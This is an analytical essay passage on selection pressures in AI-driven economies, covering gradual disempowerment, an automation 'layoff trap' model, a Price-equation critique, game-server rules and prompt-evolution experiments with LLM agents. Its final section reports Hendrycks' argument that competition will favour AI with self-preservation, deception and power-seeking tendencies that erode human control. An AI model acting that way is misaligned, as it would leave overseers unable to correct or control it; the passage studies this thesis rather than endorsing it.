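The production web is one version of a broader worry that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends to the economy, culture and the state. The paper argues that these systems serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to run. Consumers can buy coffee because they earn wages, and they earn wages because firms need workers. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and votes. But firms' need for workers probably matters more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

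Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove firms' need for people. A firm that keeps close human supervision makes decisions more slowly than one that hands them to AI. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. As firms and students anticipate automation, they invest less in human skills, which makes automation more attractive.

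The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. It could also be absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

The argument about culture is explicitly about multilevel selection. Customs and beliefs spread partly because they appeal to individuals, but communities whose customs ruined their members tended to lose out to others. This gave people some protection against the most destructive customs, which the Price equation represents as a positive between-group term for customs that keep people healthy and capable. If AI does the work, a community can neglect its people and still prosper, so the slope behind that term shrinks towards zero. Firms may lose a similar check, because a company that exhausts its staff usually suffers from mistakes and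 resignations, and replacing the staff with AI removes that consequence.

Some of the paper's scenarios don't fit the assumption that AI is obedient, such as AI systems that own themselves and an economy that builds vast computing projects for no human purpose. With obedient AI, every purchase serves some owner. The economy can still drift away from serving people who own little, and from serving people in general if organisations count as owners.

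Kulveit (2025) considers the second possibility in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He imagines that everyone has a personal AI that serves them faithfully. Corporations and states will presumably have AI too. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that individuals now account for 60% of the agency in the world, and corporations and states for 20% each. He doubts that AI would leave these shares unchanged.

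An organisation can buy more AI than almost any individual. Someone who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but can sometimes outsmart it because its members are human. A plaintiff with a cheap personal assistant would have a much poorer chance against the most powerful model available, running for as long as the company wants. Organisations also have more to gain from replacing human brains with AI. Human brains run a person well but a corporation badly, since departments lose information and decisions wait for meetings. Kulveit bets that it would be easier to upload Google than to upload a person. Finally, a company can design its agents to work together, while personal assistants serve people with different aims and have to bargain before they can act jointly.

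A modest difference in growth rates would shift influence from individuals to organisations. If organisations' influence grew by 5% a year and individuals' by 3%, the individuals' share would fall from 60% to 50% in about 21 years, even if every personal assistant did its job perfectly.

Kulveit concedes that nobody has a good theory of how differences in intelligence affect bargaining. His research group tried to study this by having different AI systems negotiate, but scaled the work down to almost nothing for lack of funding. He thinks personal assistants would help a little, and that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

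Christiano's objection to the production web applies here too. If a corporation's gains belong to its shareholders, counting its agency separately from theirs may count the same influence twice. The amount of double counting depends on who gives the orders. In a family firm, the obedient AI serves the family. In a listed company with a million small shareholders, few have a reason to give the AI detailed instructions, so it may follow a standing order to maximize the share price. In that case the firm itself fills the owner's role and is a separate candidate for the unit of selection.

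*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions how urgent the problem is. It argues that because the change is slow, people will understand it better once it starts and can use AI to respond, and that in the extreme case where everyone loses power, everyone will have a strong incentive to act. Kulveit and colleagues expect a slower response, because companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. People may also want the problem solved but be unwilling to act first.

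### Layoffs that cost every firm its customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a market in which workers are also customers. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all of the savings on wages, but the workers' lost spending reduces sales at every firm in the market. Every firm foresees this, but none will be the first to refrain from replacing its workers.

The model has $N$ identical firms, each with $L$ tasks. A person can do a task for a wage $w$, or AI can do it for $c$, so automating it saves $s = w - c$. Firm $i$ chooses the fraction $\alpha_i$ of its tasks to automate. Each further task is harder to hand over than the last, which adds a cost of $\tfrac{k}{2}L\alpha_i^2$. Workers spend a fraction $\lambda$ of their income on the firms' product, and owners spend nothing on it. Displaced workers recover a fraction $\eta$ of their lost wages from new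 jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces total sales by

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

The firms produce equal amounts and share total sales equally. They all know how automation affects demand, and they choose once, at the same time. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the average rate of automation, $\pi_i$ the profit of firm $i$ and $\Pi_0$ its profit when nobody automates. Automation then changes the firm's profit per task by

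$$\frac{\pi_i - \Pi_0}{L} = \alpha_i s - \frac{k\,\alpha_i^2}{2} - \bar\alpha\,\ell$$

When a firm automates one more task, it saves $s$ but bears only $\ell/N$ of the lost sales. If the firms could agree on a common rate, they would take all of $\ell$ into account. As long as both rates lie between 0 and 1, the competitive rate and the one that maximizes total profit are

$$\alpha_{\text{compete}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{agree}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

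The competitive rate is a firm's best choice whatever the others do, so better forecasts of their behaviour wouldn't change that choice. The gap between the two rates, $\ell(1-1/N)/k$, widens as the number of firms increases. The gap is zero for a monopolist, because it bears the whole loss of sales itself.

Suppose AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the product, displaced workers recover 30% of their wages, and $k$ equals one wage.

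| | Tasks automated | Change in profit, as a share of the original wage bill | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Firms agree on a rate | 35% | +6.1% | 75.5% |
| Seven firms compete | 65% | +1.6% | 54.5% |
| Very many firms compete | 70% | 0 | 51% |

Owners and workers are both worse off than at the agreed rate. With seven competing firms, owners still do slightly better than if AI didn't exist. With very many firms, that gain disappears, even though workers lose almost half their income.

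Owners can also lose outright. Suppose there are only two firms, AI is free to integrate and saves 0.4 of a wage per task, and each automated task costs the market 0.5 of a wage in sales, split evenly between the firms. If one firm automates everything, it gains 0.4 and loses 0.25, netting 0.15 per task, while its rival loses 0.25. If both automate, each loses 0.1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each firm does better by automating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither automated.

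The model contains no selection, because the firms are identical and choose only once. If they instead differed in how much they automated, and grew in line with their profits, the loss $\ell\bar\alpha$ would lower average growth but not affect the covariance between automation and growth, because it is the same for every firm in the market. Without integration costs, selection for automation would depend only on $s$, however many customers the market lost to layoffs. In the two-firm example, the firm that automates alone gains only 0.15 but outgrows its rival by 0.4.

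Holding back from automation therefore resembles refusing to charge hidden fees, except that the market takes the place of the firm with a shared name. The benefit $b$ of everyone's restraint is $\ell$ and the private cost is $s$, so the earlier threshold becomes

$$\ell F > s$$

where $F$ is the share of the variation in automation that lies between markets. This condition is hard to meet when AI is cheap. As $c$ approaches zero, $s$ approaches the full wage, and $\ell$ can never be more than that.

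An agreement among some of the firms would reduce the excess automation but not remove it, because firms outside the agreement would get the extra sales and automate as before. Even an agreement among all of them would be hard to keep, because any firm that cheated would gain, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that a firm can't verify how much its rivals automate. An obedient AI could help draft the agreement and would still help its owner break it if told to.

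A tax of $\ell(1-1/N)$ per automated task would bring competing firms to the agreed rate. In the example with seven firms, that is 30% of a wage. A tax on profits wouldn't change the rate, since whatever maximizes profit also maximizes a fixed fraction of it. A universal basic income wouldn't change it either, because people receive it whether or not firms automate. Unlike a treaty, common ownership can hold firms to the agreed rate. An investor who owned all seven firms would bear the whole loss of sales and would want them to stop automating at 35%. An AI that obeyed this investor would stop there, but seven AI systems ordered to maximize the profits of seven separate firms would automate further.

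Better AI increases the excess automation. If AI also produces more per task than a person does, each firm automates further to take market share from the others, but the gains in market share cancel out when all firms do this. Consumers benefit from lower prices, but the model's measure of welfare leaves out this benefit.

The main doubt about the model is whether the lost spending disappears. Owners who save their extra income make more money available to lend, and interest rates should fall until somebody else borrows and spends it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in a frictionless economy this would restore demand and leave no case for the tax. They reply that interest rates can't fall much when they are already near zero, and that displaced workers often can't borrow against future earnings. But their model has only one market and one period, so it can't show how much demand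 would return. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little.

The excess also disappears when AI is so cheap that firms would agree to automate everything. Workers still lose their wages, but competition between firms is no longer the cause. At that point, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits, although this policy does not slow automation before then.

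There is little evidence so far on whether the trap exists outside the model. US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them, or roughly 5%. Falling profits in industries with many competitors and mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to test this.

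### People and AI as members of one firm

Automation also changes who makes up a firm. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, adapts the two-level Price equation to firms whose members include both people and AI agents. The trait is performance, $\pi$. A member's fitness, $w$, is its success in gaining influence and resources, such as promotions for a person or computing power for an AI agent. With H for humans and A for AI, his equation is

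$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar w\,\Delta\bar\pi ={}& \mathrm{Cov}(w_g,\pi_g) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_H(w,\pi)\big] + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_A(w,\pi)\big]\\
&+ \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w_H,\pi_A)\big] + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w_A,\pi_H)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term compares firms. The second compares people within the same firm, and the third compares AI agents within the same firm. The last two are cross terms, which relate the fitness of people to the performance of AI and the fitness of AI to the performance of people.

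The equation is not a correct form of the Price equation. To see why, treat the people and the AI agents in one firm as two groups, and let $p$ be the AI agents' share of the firm. The law of total covariance, which also separates selection between groups from selection within them, gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Cov}_g(w,\pi) ={}& (1-p)\,\mathrm{Cov}_H(w,\pi) + p\,\mathrm{Cov}_A(w,\pi)\\
&+ p(1-p)\,(\bar w_A-\bar w_H)(\bar\pi_A-\bar\pi_H)
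\end{aligned}
$$

Harré's second and third terms lack the weights $1-p$ and $p$, so in a firm that is half people and half AI, they add up to twice the correct amount. His equation also omits the last term, which depends on the gaps between AI and people in average fitness and average performance.

The cross terms don't supply what is missing. In his appendix, Harré calculates them from pairs of a person and an AI agent that work together. The first cross term multiplies the amount by which the person's fitness exceeds the average for people in the firm by the amount by which the agent's performance exceeds the average for AI, then averages these products, giving more weight to pairs that interact more. If every person works equally with every agent, the term is always zero, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Otherwise it measures whether more successful people tend to work with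 better agents. That may be worth knowing, but the covariance is already complete without this term, so adding it generally makes the two sides of the equation unequal. A person's fitness already includes any boost that a good AI agent gives to their career. Contextual analysis could estimate the size of that boost by including the agent's performance in the regression.

A customer service department illustrates the missing term. It starts the year with 80 people and 20 AI agents, each handling the same number of calls. The trait is the share of complaints that end in a refund the company didn't owe. Each person gives such refunds in 30% of cases, while the AI agents, which follow the owner's instructions, give them in 10%. By the end of the year the department has 60 people and 60 AI agents, and no person or agent has changed how often they give these refunds.

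The average falls from 26% to 20%. People have a fitness of 0.75, AI agents have a fitness of 3, and the department as a whole has grown by a factor of 1.2. The missing term is

$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times (3-0.75) \times (0.10-0.30) = -0.072$$

Dividing by 1.2 gives −0.06, which is the whole change. In Harré's equation, every term for this department is zero, including the cross terms, because its people don't differ from one another and neither do its AI agents.

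The missing term measures the effect of replacing people with AI. Divided by average fitness, it equals the change in AI's share of the work multiplied by the difference in the trait between AI and the people it replaces, here $0.3 \times (-0.2)$. The term is therefore large when firms automate quickly and that difference is large. A firm's first AI agent has no predecessor, so its effect belongs to the extra term for newcomers instead.

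Replacing people with obedient AI moves a firm's conduct towards its owner's wishes, whatever they are. In the example, customers lose refunds because employees had been more generous than the owner wanted. Employees have scruples, loyalties and moods, so an owner who wants them to stop giving refunds has to persuade or watch them. An owner using obedient AI doesn't have to do either. If the owner had wanted generous refunds and the staff had been stingy, the same replacement would have raised the average.

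Whether replacing people with AI agents counts as selection depends on the unit. If the units are members of the department, the change is selection, because the number of AI agents has grown relative to the number of people. If the units are desks, the change is transmission, because a desk's trait changes when an AI agent takes it over from a person.

Calculating the term requires a measure of fitness that covers both people and AI. Harré suggests promotions, salaries and peer influence for people, and usage, computing power and frequency of updates for AI, but a promotion rate can't be subtracted from processor hours. A share of tasks or a share of the budget would work for both, though the two could give quite different answers, because AI may handle half of the calls for a twentieth of the cost.

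The equation also has no transmission term, which is a serious omission for AI because, as Harré notes, AI can adapt within milliseconds while people take days or weeks. If the company retrained its 20 original agents to give more refunds, the average would rise even though no agent or person had gained a larger share.

### Rules that spread from firm to firm

Harré's second model concerns the rules under which people and AI work together. He draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. She found that lasting arrangements tend to punish first offences lightly and repeat offences more heavily.

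His example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with outcomes in years of jail. Two players who cooperate get one year each, and two who defect get two years each. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets three years. Defecting therefore saves a player one year whatever the other does. The firm adds a penalty for defecting that grows with the number of times the player has defected before. If the penalty is 0.4 years per earlier defection, defecting again adds 0.8 years for a player with two earlier defections, so it still saves 0.2 years overall. For a player with three, the penalty is 1.2 years, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. An AI agent that plans ahead may cooperate from the start to avoid a record of defections.

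These sanctions work within a firm because it can see which members defected and punish them. They can't stop the automation race, because that race is between firms. The tax on automated tasks is the equivalent sanction between firms, and an authority above them has to impose it.

Harré then lets sets of rules compete. Let $r_j$ be the fraction of firms that use rule set $j$. It changes according to the replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory:

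$$\frac{dr_j}{dt} = r_j\,(V_j-\bar V), \qquad V_j = \theta_H\,\bar\pi_{H,j} + \theta_A\,\bar\pi_{A,j} + \gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}_j(\pi_H,\pi_A) - \kappa_j$$

Here $V_j$ is the fitness of the rule set, which depends on how well people and AI perform under the rules, whether their performance rises and falls together, and the cost $\kappa_j$ of monitoring and enforcement. Rule sets with above-average fitness spread. In this model, the firm is the interactor and the rule set is the replicator. Central sanctions compete with cheaper habits that members enforce themselves, such as tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move.

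Which rules win depends on the weights $\theta_H$ and $\theta_A$, which Harré doesn't estimate. Suppose that under one rule set people and AI both perform at 1.0, and enforcement costs 0.2. Under another, people perform at 0.6, AI performs at 1.3 and enforcement costs 0.1. If we ignore the covariance and set the weights at 0.7 for people and 0.3 for AI, the first rule set has the higher fitness, at 0.80 against 0.71. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.85 to 0.80. A firm that hands more of its work to AI presumably depends less on how well its people perform, so automation could reverse the direction of selection among rules. This is a testable form of the loss of protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

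Harré offers four cases in support of his framework, but he doesn't measure a covariance or compare the growth of firms under different rules in any of them. Two of the cases, the internet's naming authority ICANN and the lobster fisheries of Maine, don't involve AI. ICANN is also a single organisation without rivals, so its reforms show adaptation and not selection among organisations.

Amazon's scheduling software, which does involve AI, gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. This complied with company policy but led to absences, accidents and protests, until Amazon abandoned the software. Harré calls this negative selection against bad rules, but it could equally be a company learning from a mistake, which belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation if firms are the units of selection. He also states that trading firms with transparent oversight have fewer sudden crashes,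 but the passage he quotes in support only proposes stricter regulation of the largest traders.

The lobster fisheries come closest to selection between groups. Groups of fishers from the same harbour defend informal territories, warning intruders first and destroying their gear if they return. According to Harré, the groups that cooperate better are more successful in the long run. He gives no figures for their catches or growth, so the case illustrates the theory without testing it.

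## Strategies that are copied: game-server rules and AI prompts

Harré's rule sets spread from firm to firm only in his equations. Economists have treated business practices as what spreads since at least 1982, when Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Knudsen (2004), in *General selection theory and economic evolution*, combined Price's mathematics with Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors to clarify what selection means in an economy and what part routines might play. On this view, firms compete and copy routines.

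Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, define a routine as an organised group's disposition to respond to certain cues in a certain way. This disposition is distinct from the behaviour, so a firm still has its routines when it is closed for the weekend. Routines spread when employees take them to a new job, when consultants teach them, or when a company sets up the same kind of team at a new plant.

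They count the firm as an interactor partly because its routines usually die with it. Employees' personal habits fail this test, because people keep them when the firm closes. An AI prompt rented from a supplier would fail it too, because the supplier can sell the same prompt to a competitor after the firm goes bankrupt. Such a prompt's success therefore depends less on the fate of any one firm than a routine's does.

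A practice can spread because the firms that use it grow, or because other firms copy it. Suppose ten equal firms all grow by 5% in a year. Two of them put all their profit into computing power from the start, and four others copy this policy during the year, so the policy's share rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If the units are firms, the selection term is zero because every firm grew equally, and transmission accounts for the whole change of +0.4. If the units are copies of a policy, this policy tripled from two copies to six, while the old one halved from eight to four. Average fitness is 1, so the selection term is

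$$0.2\times 3 - 1\times 0.2 = 0.4$$

and the transmission term is zero.

The simulations in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) use the second kind of accounting. An agent that imitates another counts as its descendant, as a child would, and mutations of strategy go into the transmission term. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who each choose an AI model and a general attitude for their assistant. Unsuccessful users imitate more successful ones instead of going out of business. Each choice also has a 0.25% chance of changing at random, so the mix of strategies never settles completely.

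### Rules on game servers

Groups of people play the building game Minecraft together on servers, which compete for players. Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution*, used the Price equation to study how rules spread among these servers. They collected data on 370,000 servers between November 2014 and November 2016, then dropped those that were offline throughout, lasted less than a month or didn't report their rules in full. About 14,000 remained (the paper gives both 14,859 and 13,859).

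Administrators set a server's rules by installing plugins, small programs that enforce the rules automatically. Of the nearly 20,000 plugins available, Zhong and colleagues studied four types that affect how a server is governed. Administrative rules give administrators more control over players, and information rules help administrators share information with players. Communication rules help players talk to one another, and economic rules protect property and allow trade. Half of all servers last no more than nine weeks, so they measured changes month by month.

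For each type of rule, the trait $z_i$ is the share of server $i$'s rules that are of that type. If four of a server's ten plugins are administrative, $z_i$ for administrative rules is 0.4. Let $p_i$ be the server's share of all active players. Zhong and colleagues call the average trait, $m = \sum_i p_i z_i$, the rule type's reach. A server's fitness is the growth in its number of players. The reach of administrative rules can therefore grow because servers that rely on them attract players faster than others, or because administrators install more of them.

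Zhong and colleagues write the Price equation as

$$\Delta m = \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i) + \mathrm{E}(\delta_i)$$

where $\beta$ is the slope of relative growth on the trait and $\delta_i$ is the change in a server's own mix of rules. They didn't calculate the two terms from each server's records. Instead, they took 23 dates, compared a rule type's reach with its variance among servers on each date, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is their estimate of selection. The intercept is their estimate of everything else, which they call stochastic forces, although it includes administrators' deliberate experiments and preferences.

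| Type of rule | Selection (slope) | Other forces (intercept) | Best share for long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 0.117 | −3.602 | 100% |
| Information | 0.147 | Not clearly different from 0 | 70% |
| Communication | Not clearly different from 0 | Not clearly different from 0 | 15% |
| Economic | Not clearly different from 0 | Not clearly different from 0 | 42% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that selection favoured administrative and information rules, while other forces reduced the share of administrative rules.

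These estimates are doubtful for several reasons. The trait is a fraction, so its average can't change by more than 1 in a month, and an intercept of −3.602 must be on some other scale. The paper also describes the points on its graph as showing reach, although the equation calls for the change in reach. If the points do show reach, the slope shows only that administrative rules reached more players when servers differed more, which isn't selection. The method also assumes that changes in a server's rules are unrelated to its growth, but among the manufacturers that Dosi and colleagues studied, the firms that had just improved were the ones that grew. Calculating both terms directly from each server's players and plugins would avoid these problems, but it would still leave out the roughly 70,000 servers that failed within a month, where selection may have been strongest.

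Even an accurate selection term would not establish the direction of causation. Administrative rules may attract players, but a growing number of players may also require more administration, as Zhong and colleagues point out.

The equation also classifies copying differently from Zhong and colleagues, who describe imitation of successful servers as a kind of selection. An existing server that copies a successful one changes its own mix of rules, so the copying enters $\delta_i$ together with blind imitation and error. A new server that copies has no predecessor, so it strictly needs the extra term for newcomers. To count all this copying as selection, the researchers would have to know which server each administrator had copied, and their data don't include that.

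The last column of the table comes from a second method, bet-hedging, which Zhong and colleagues used because conditions change. They divided the two years into periods when administrative and information rules together outgrew the other two types and periods when they didn't. They calculated which mix would make each type grow fastest across both kinds of period. Information rules, for example, would grow fastest in a mix with about 30% other rules, which help servers through periods when information rules are less useful. If this is right, a rule's spread depends partly on the rules that accompany it, and the thing worth copying may be a bundle of rules. The division into only two kinds of period is fairly arbitrary, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

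### A market for arithmetic

Copying is easier to trace in an experiment, where researchers can record the source of every copy. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 AI agents, all running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

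Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for an incorrect answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) the agent produced. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the experimenters replaced it with a new agent. The new agent's prompt was a rewritten copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random.

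Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did the rewriting. It was instructed to vary the prompt and could add or remove sentences, change constraints or alter the framing. The instructions didn't mention the market. The agents had no information about the payments, no feedback and no memory, so they couldn't scheme to survive.

At first, a typical agent in either market would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round. An agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units per round in the market with fines, and one that used 309 tokens lost 209 in the market with charges. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the first market or at most 100 tokens per answer in the second. The table shows averages over ten runs and includes a third condition with no market.

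| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original prompts with surviving descendants | Largest lineage's share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No market | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Prompts in the market with fines came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the market with charges included "Silence is mandatory". Agents in the market with charges ended up giving wrong answers nine times out of ten. The average agent there was still losing 60 units per round, so selection could still shorten the answers further.

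That market selected directly for short answers and did not penalise accuracy. Accuracy still fell, because a model that works through a problem in writing makes fewer mistakes but uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. This is the indirect selection that Holm and colleagues describe for firms.

### The model's habits when it rewrites prompts

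The way the model rewrites prompts could also change accuracy. If the model tends to add "work step by step", accuracy will rise with each copy even when accurate agents do no better in the market. In the Price equation, the selection term measures the effect of market success, and the transmission term measures the effect of rewriting.

The condition with no market, which had no payments or bankruptcies, separates the effect of selection from that of rewriting. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. A prompt's accuracy therefore had no effect on its chances of survival. The selection term was zero apart from luck, so any consistent trend had to come from rewriting. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points and token use rose by 73. With only ten runs, neither change was statistically significant,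 but the model may well tend to make prompts more thorough.

Compared with the neutral runs, accuracy ended 27 points higher in the market with fines and 57 points lower in the market with charges, so selection seems to have been stronger in the market with charges. The changes between the first round and the last suggest the reverse, since accuracy rose by 57 points with fines and fell by 27 with charges. But those changes also include the effect of rewriting. Selection for short answers apparently had to overcome a tendency to rewrite prompts in the opposite direction. Token use in the market with fines was higher than in the neutral runs, but not significantly, so rewriting alone might explain it.

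The comparison gives only a rough estimate of the two terms. About two agents were replaced per round in both the neutral runs and the market with charges, but only 0.74 in the market with fines. Prompts in that market were rewritten fewer times, so rewriting probably added less than 29 points to their accuracy. The effect of rewriting may also depend on the prompt, since a demand for silence gives the model different text to rewrite than a request for rigour does. Comparing each prompt's accuracy with that of its descendants would give a more exact estimate.

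Family trees of prompts should also be compared with the neutral runs. In those runs, chance alone reduced the 20 original prompts to an average of 6.7 with surviving descendants. A common ancestor for most agents' prompts in an industry is therefore weak evidence of selection. In eight of the ten runs of the market with charges, every agent at the end descended from a single prompt, which never happened in the neutral runs.

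*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an earlier experiment without this control, in which populations of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units, and in every round half of the agents decide how much to give to a partner. The partner receives twice that amount, so everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but an agent can gain even more by receiving without giving. Donors see how generous their partner was in the previous round, so they can reward generosity. After 12 rounds, the richer half survives. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own strategies.

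Whether cooperation grew over ten generations depended on the model. In the best run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation, while in the best run with GPT-4o it fell by 1.65%. Selection may explain part of the rise, because generous agents were more likely to survive in several generations of the Claude run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The trends could therefore come largely from how each model writes strategies.

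Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and suggest comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. Another test would be to keep six agents at random instead of the richest six. Even if rewriting had a clear effect, that effect might not be just a habit of style, because the agents knew the rules and their goal. A new agent could think of a better strategy before it played, much as a manager might improve on a competitor's policy while adopting it. In the Price equation, such an improvement is also part of transmission.

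### Success for the strategy, not the user

Although agents in the arithmetic market went bankrupt, their owners wouldn't have to. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that the replacements could represent owners who try different prompts, drop those that do badly and copy those that do well. If each of the 20 prompts belonged to a different company, all 20 companies could still be in business after 25 rounds, with the same owners and market shares. A statistical office that recorded only the size of each company would find no selection, even though nearly the whole industry was now using descendants of one prompt.

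In the market with charges, the winning prompt would save money for an owner who cared only about profit, but it would defeat the aim of an owner who wanted customers to get correct answers. A fully obedient AI that knew the owner's aim would presumably point out the conflict, but the agents in the experiment had only their prompts to work from. Owners are most likely to miss the problem where nobody checks the answers.

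Copying can leave owners worse off by their own standards. Suppose the three restrained partners in firm A, from the earlier example, copy their faster-growing colleague and charge hidden fees too. All four then grow by a factor of 1.0, which is less than any of them grew before. The partners copied hidden fees because they had outperformed restraint, but that success depended on other partners not charging them.

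An obedient AI that understood the growth rule could prevent that mistake by pointing out that a partner gains nothing by switching. Such advice would do less to stop the automation race that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, where a participant does gain by switching.

Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) argue in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* that selection need not bring improvement. Zhong and colleagues make a similar point about game servers. A rule's reach measures how many players live under it, not whether they enjoy the game.

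### Do strategies change too much in copying?

A common objection is that strategies aren't replicators because people rarely copy them accurately. A manager who adopts a rival's bonus scheme will adapt it, and after a few adoptions little of the original may remain. Hodgson and Knudsen cite the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who made this kind of argument against the idea that culture consists of self-copying "memes". They accept that routines are much less durable than genes and are copied much less accurately, but think routines are good enough on both counts to be replicators. In *Underqualified*, they reply to another critic, Matt Gers, who doubts the concept of a replicator and would prefer to grade different kinds of inheritance.

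The Price equation also makes inheritance a matter of degree. Suppose that copying a strategy with trait $z_i$ produces, on average, a strategy with the trait

$$z_i' = h\,z_i + (1-h)\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the value that copiers tend towards whatever the original was like, and $h$ measures the accuracy of copying, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for no systematic change. Let $S$ be the selection term. If copies replace all the old strategies in each generation, the average changes by

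$$\Delta\bar z = hS + (1-h)(\mu - \bar z)$$

Random errors don't appear in this formula because they cancel out in a large population. If $S$ stays the same and $h$ is less than 1, the average eventually settles at

$$\bar z^{*} = \mu + \frac{h}{1-h}\,S$$

For example, let the trait be the share of profit that a company's policy assigns to human welfare. Managers who adapt policies tend to move this share towards 30%, and selection lowers the average by 2 percentage points per generation. If $h$ is 0.9, the average settles at 12%. If $h$ is 0.5, it settles at 28%, and if $h$ is zero, it stays at 30%. Inaccurate copying therefore weakens the cumulative effect of selection, but removes it only if copies don't resemble their originals at all.

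The arithmetic market tests the objection fairly severely, because the model rewrote every prompt it copied and could change almost anything. Although the wording changed from copy to copy, prompts for short answers preserved enough of their behaviour for a single lineage to fill 93% of the population. Hodgson and Knudsen make a similar point about copying habits, which is that two people with the same habit behave alike but needn't have the same brain connections. The experiment doesn't show that human organisations copy routines this well, and a routine also has to fit the habits of the firm that receives it.

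The objection has more force against the study of game servers because of what the study measures, not because plugins change. Administrators copy plugins, but the study tracks the share of a server's plugins that are administrative, which nobody necessarily copies. If a server with ten plugins, five of them administrative, adds one for trade, its administrative share falls from 50% to 45% even though it has kept all five. Some of the negative force on administrative rules could therefore come from servers adding rules of other types.

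Perfect copying would cause a different problem, because selection needs a supply of new variants. Hodgson and Knudsen call selection "generative" when copying itself produces new variants. If companies could only choose from 20 fixed prompts, selection among prompts would end once every company used the same one. In the experiment, inaccurate copying kept producing new prompts.

Some strategies are also copied more accurately than others. The instruction "Answer without showing your work" is probably easier to pass on intact than a page of advice about when to give a customer a refund. If so, copying favours simple policies even when they earn no more than subtle ones. Christiano had a similar worry that persuasion might favour simple ideologies.

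## AI models and settings as the thing selected

A computer can copy an AI configuration exactly, so a configuration can pass on its traits more reliably than a business routine does. Configurations also differ, and users keep the ones that work and drop the others, so all of Lewontin's conditions for selection can hold.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition of this kind favours selfish AI. In his lecture slides (2024), he reasons that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies that erode human control. An agent is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that leave more copies of it in use, whether or not it has feelings. Hendrycks expects self-preservation, deception and power-seeking to have this effect. The pressure comes from companies and armed forces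 competing with their rivals.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that this reasoning fits wild animals better than domesticated ones. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on what the selection rewards and who controls reproduction. He gives the example of dogs in a piece for Human Progress. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, so most dogs are safe with their owners. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

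Obedient AI is domesticated by this standard, since it copies itself only when its owner wants it to. Selection still acts on it through owners' choices. People bred pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression towards other animals, and companies might do something similar with AI. If purchasing agents that bargain hard save more money than polite ones, agents that are obedient to their owners and unpleasant to suppliers will spread. A company that prefers the polite agent can keep it, but it may lose market share as a result, a risk that dog owners don't face.

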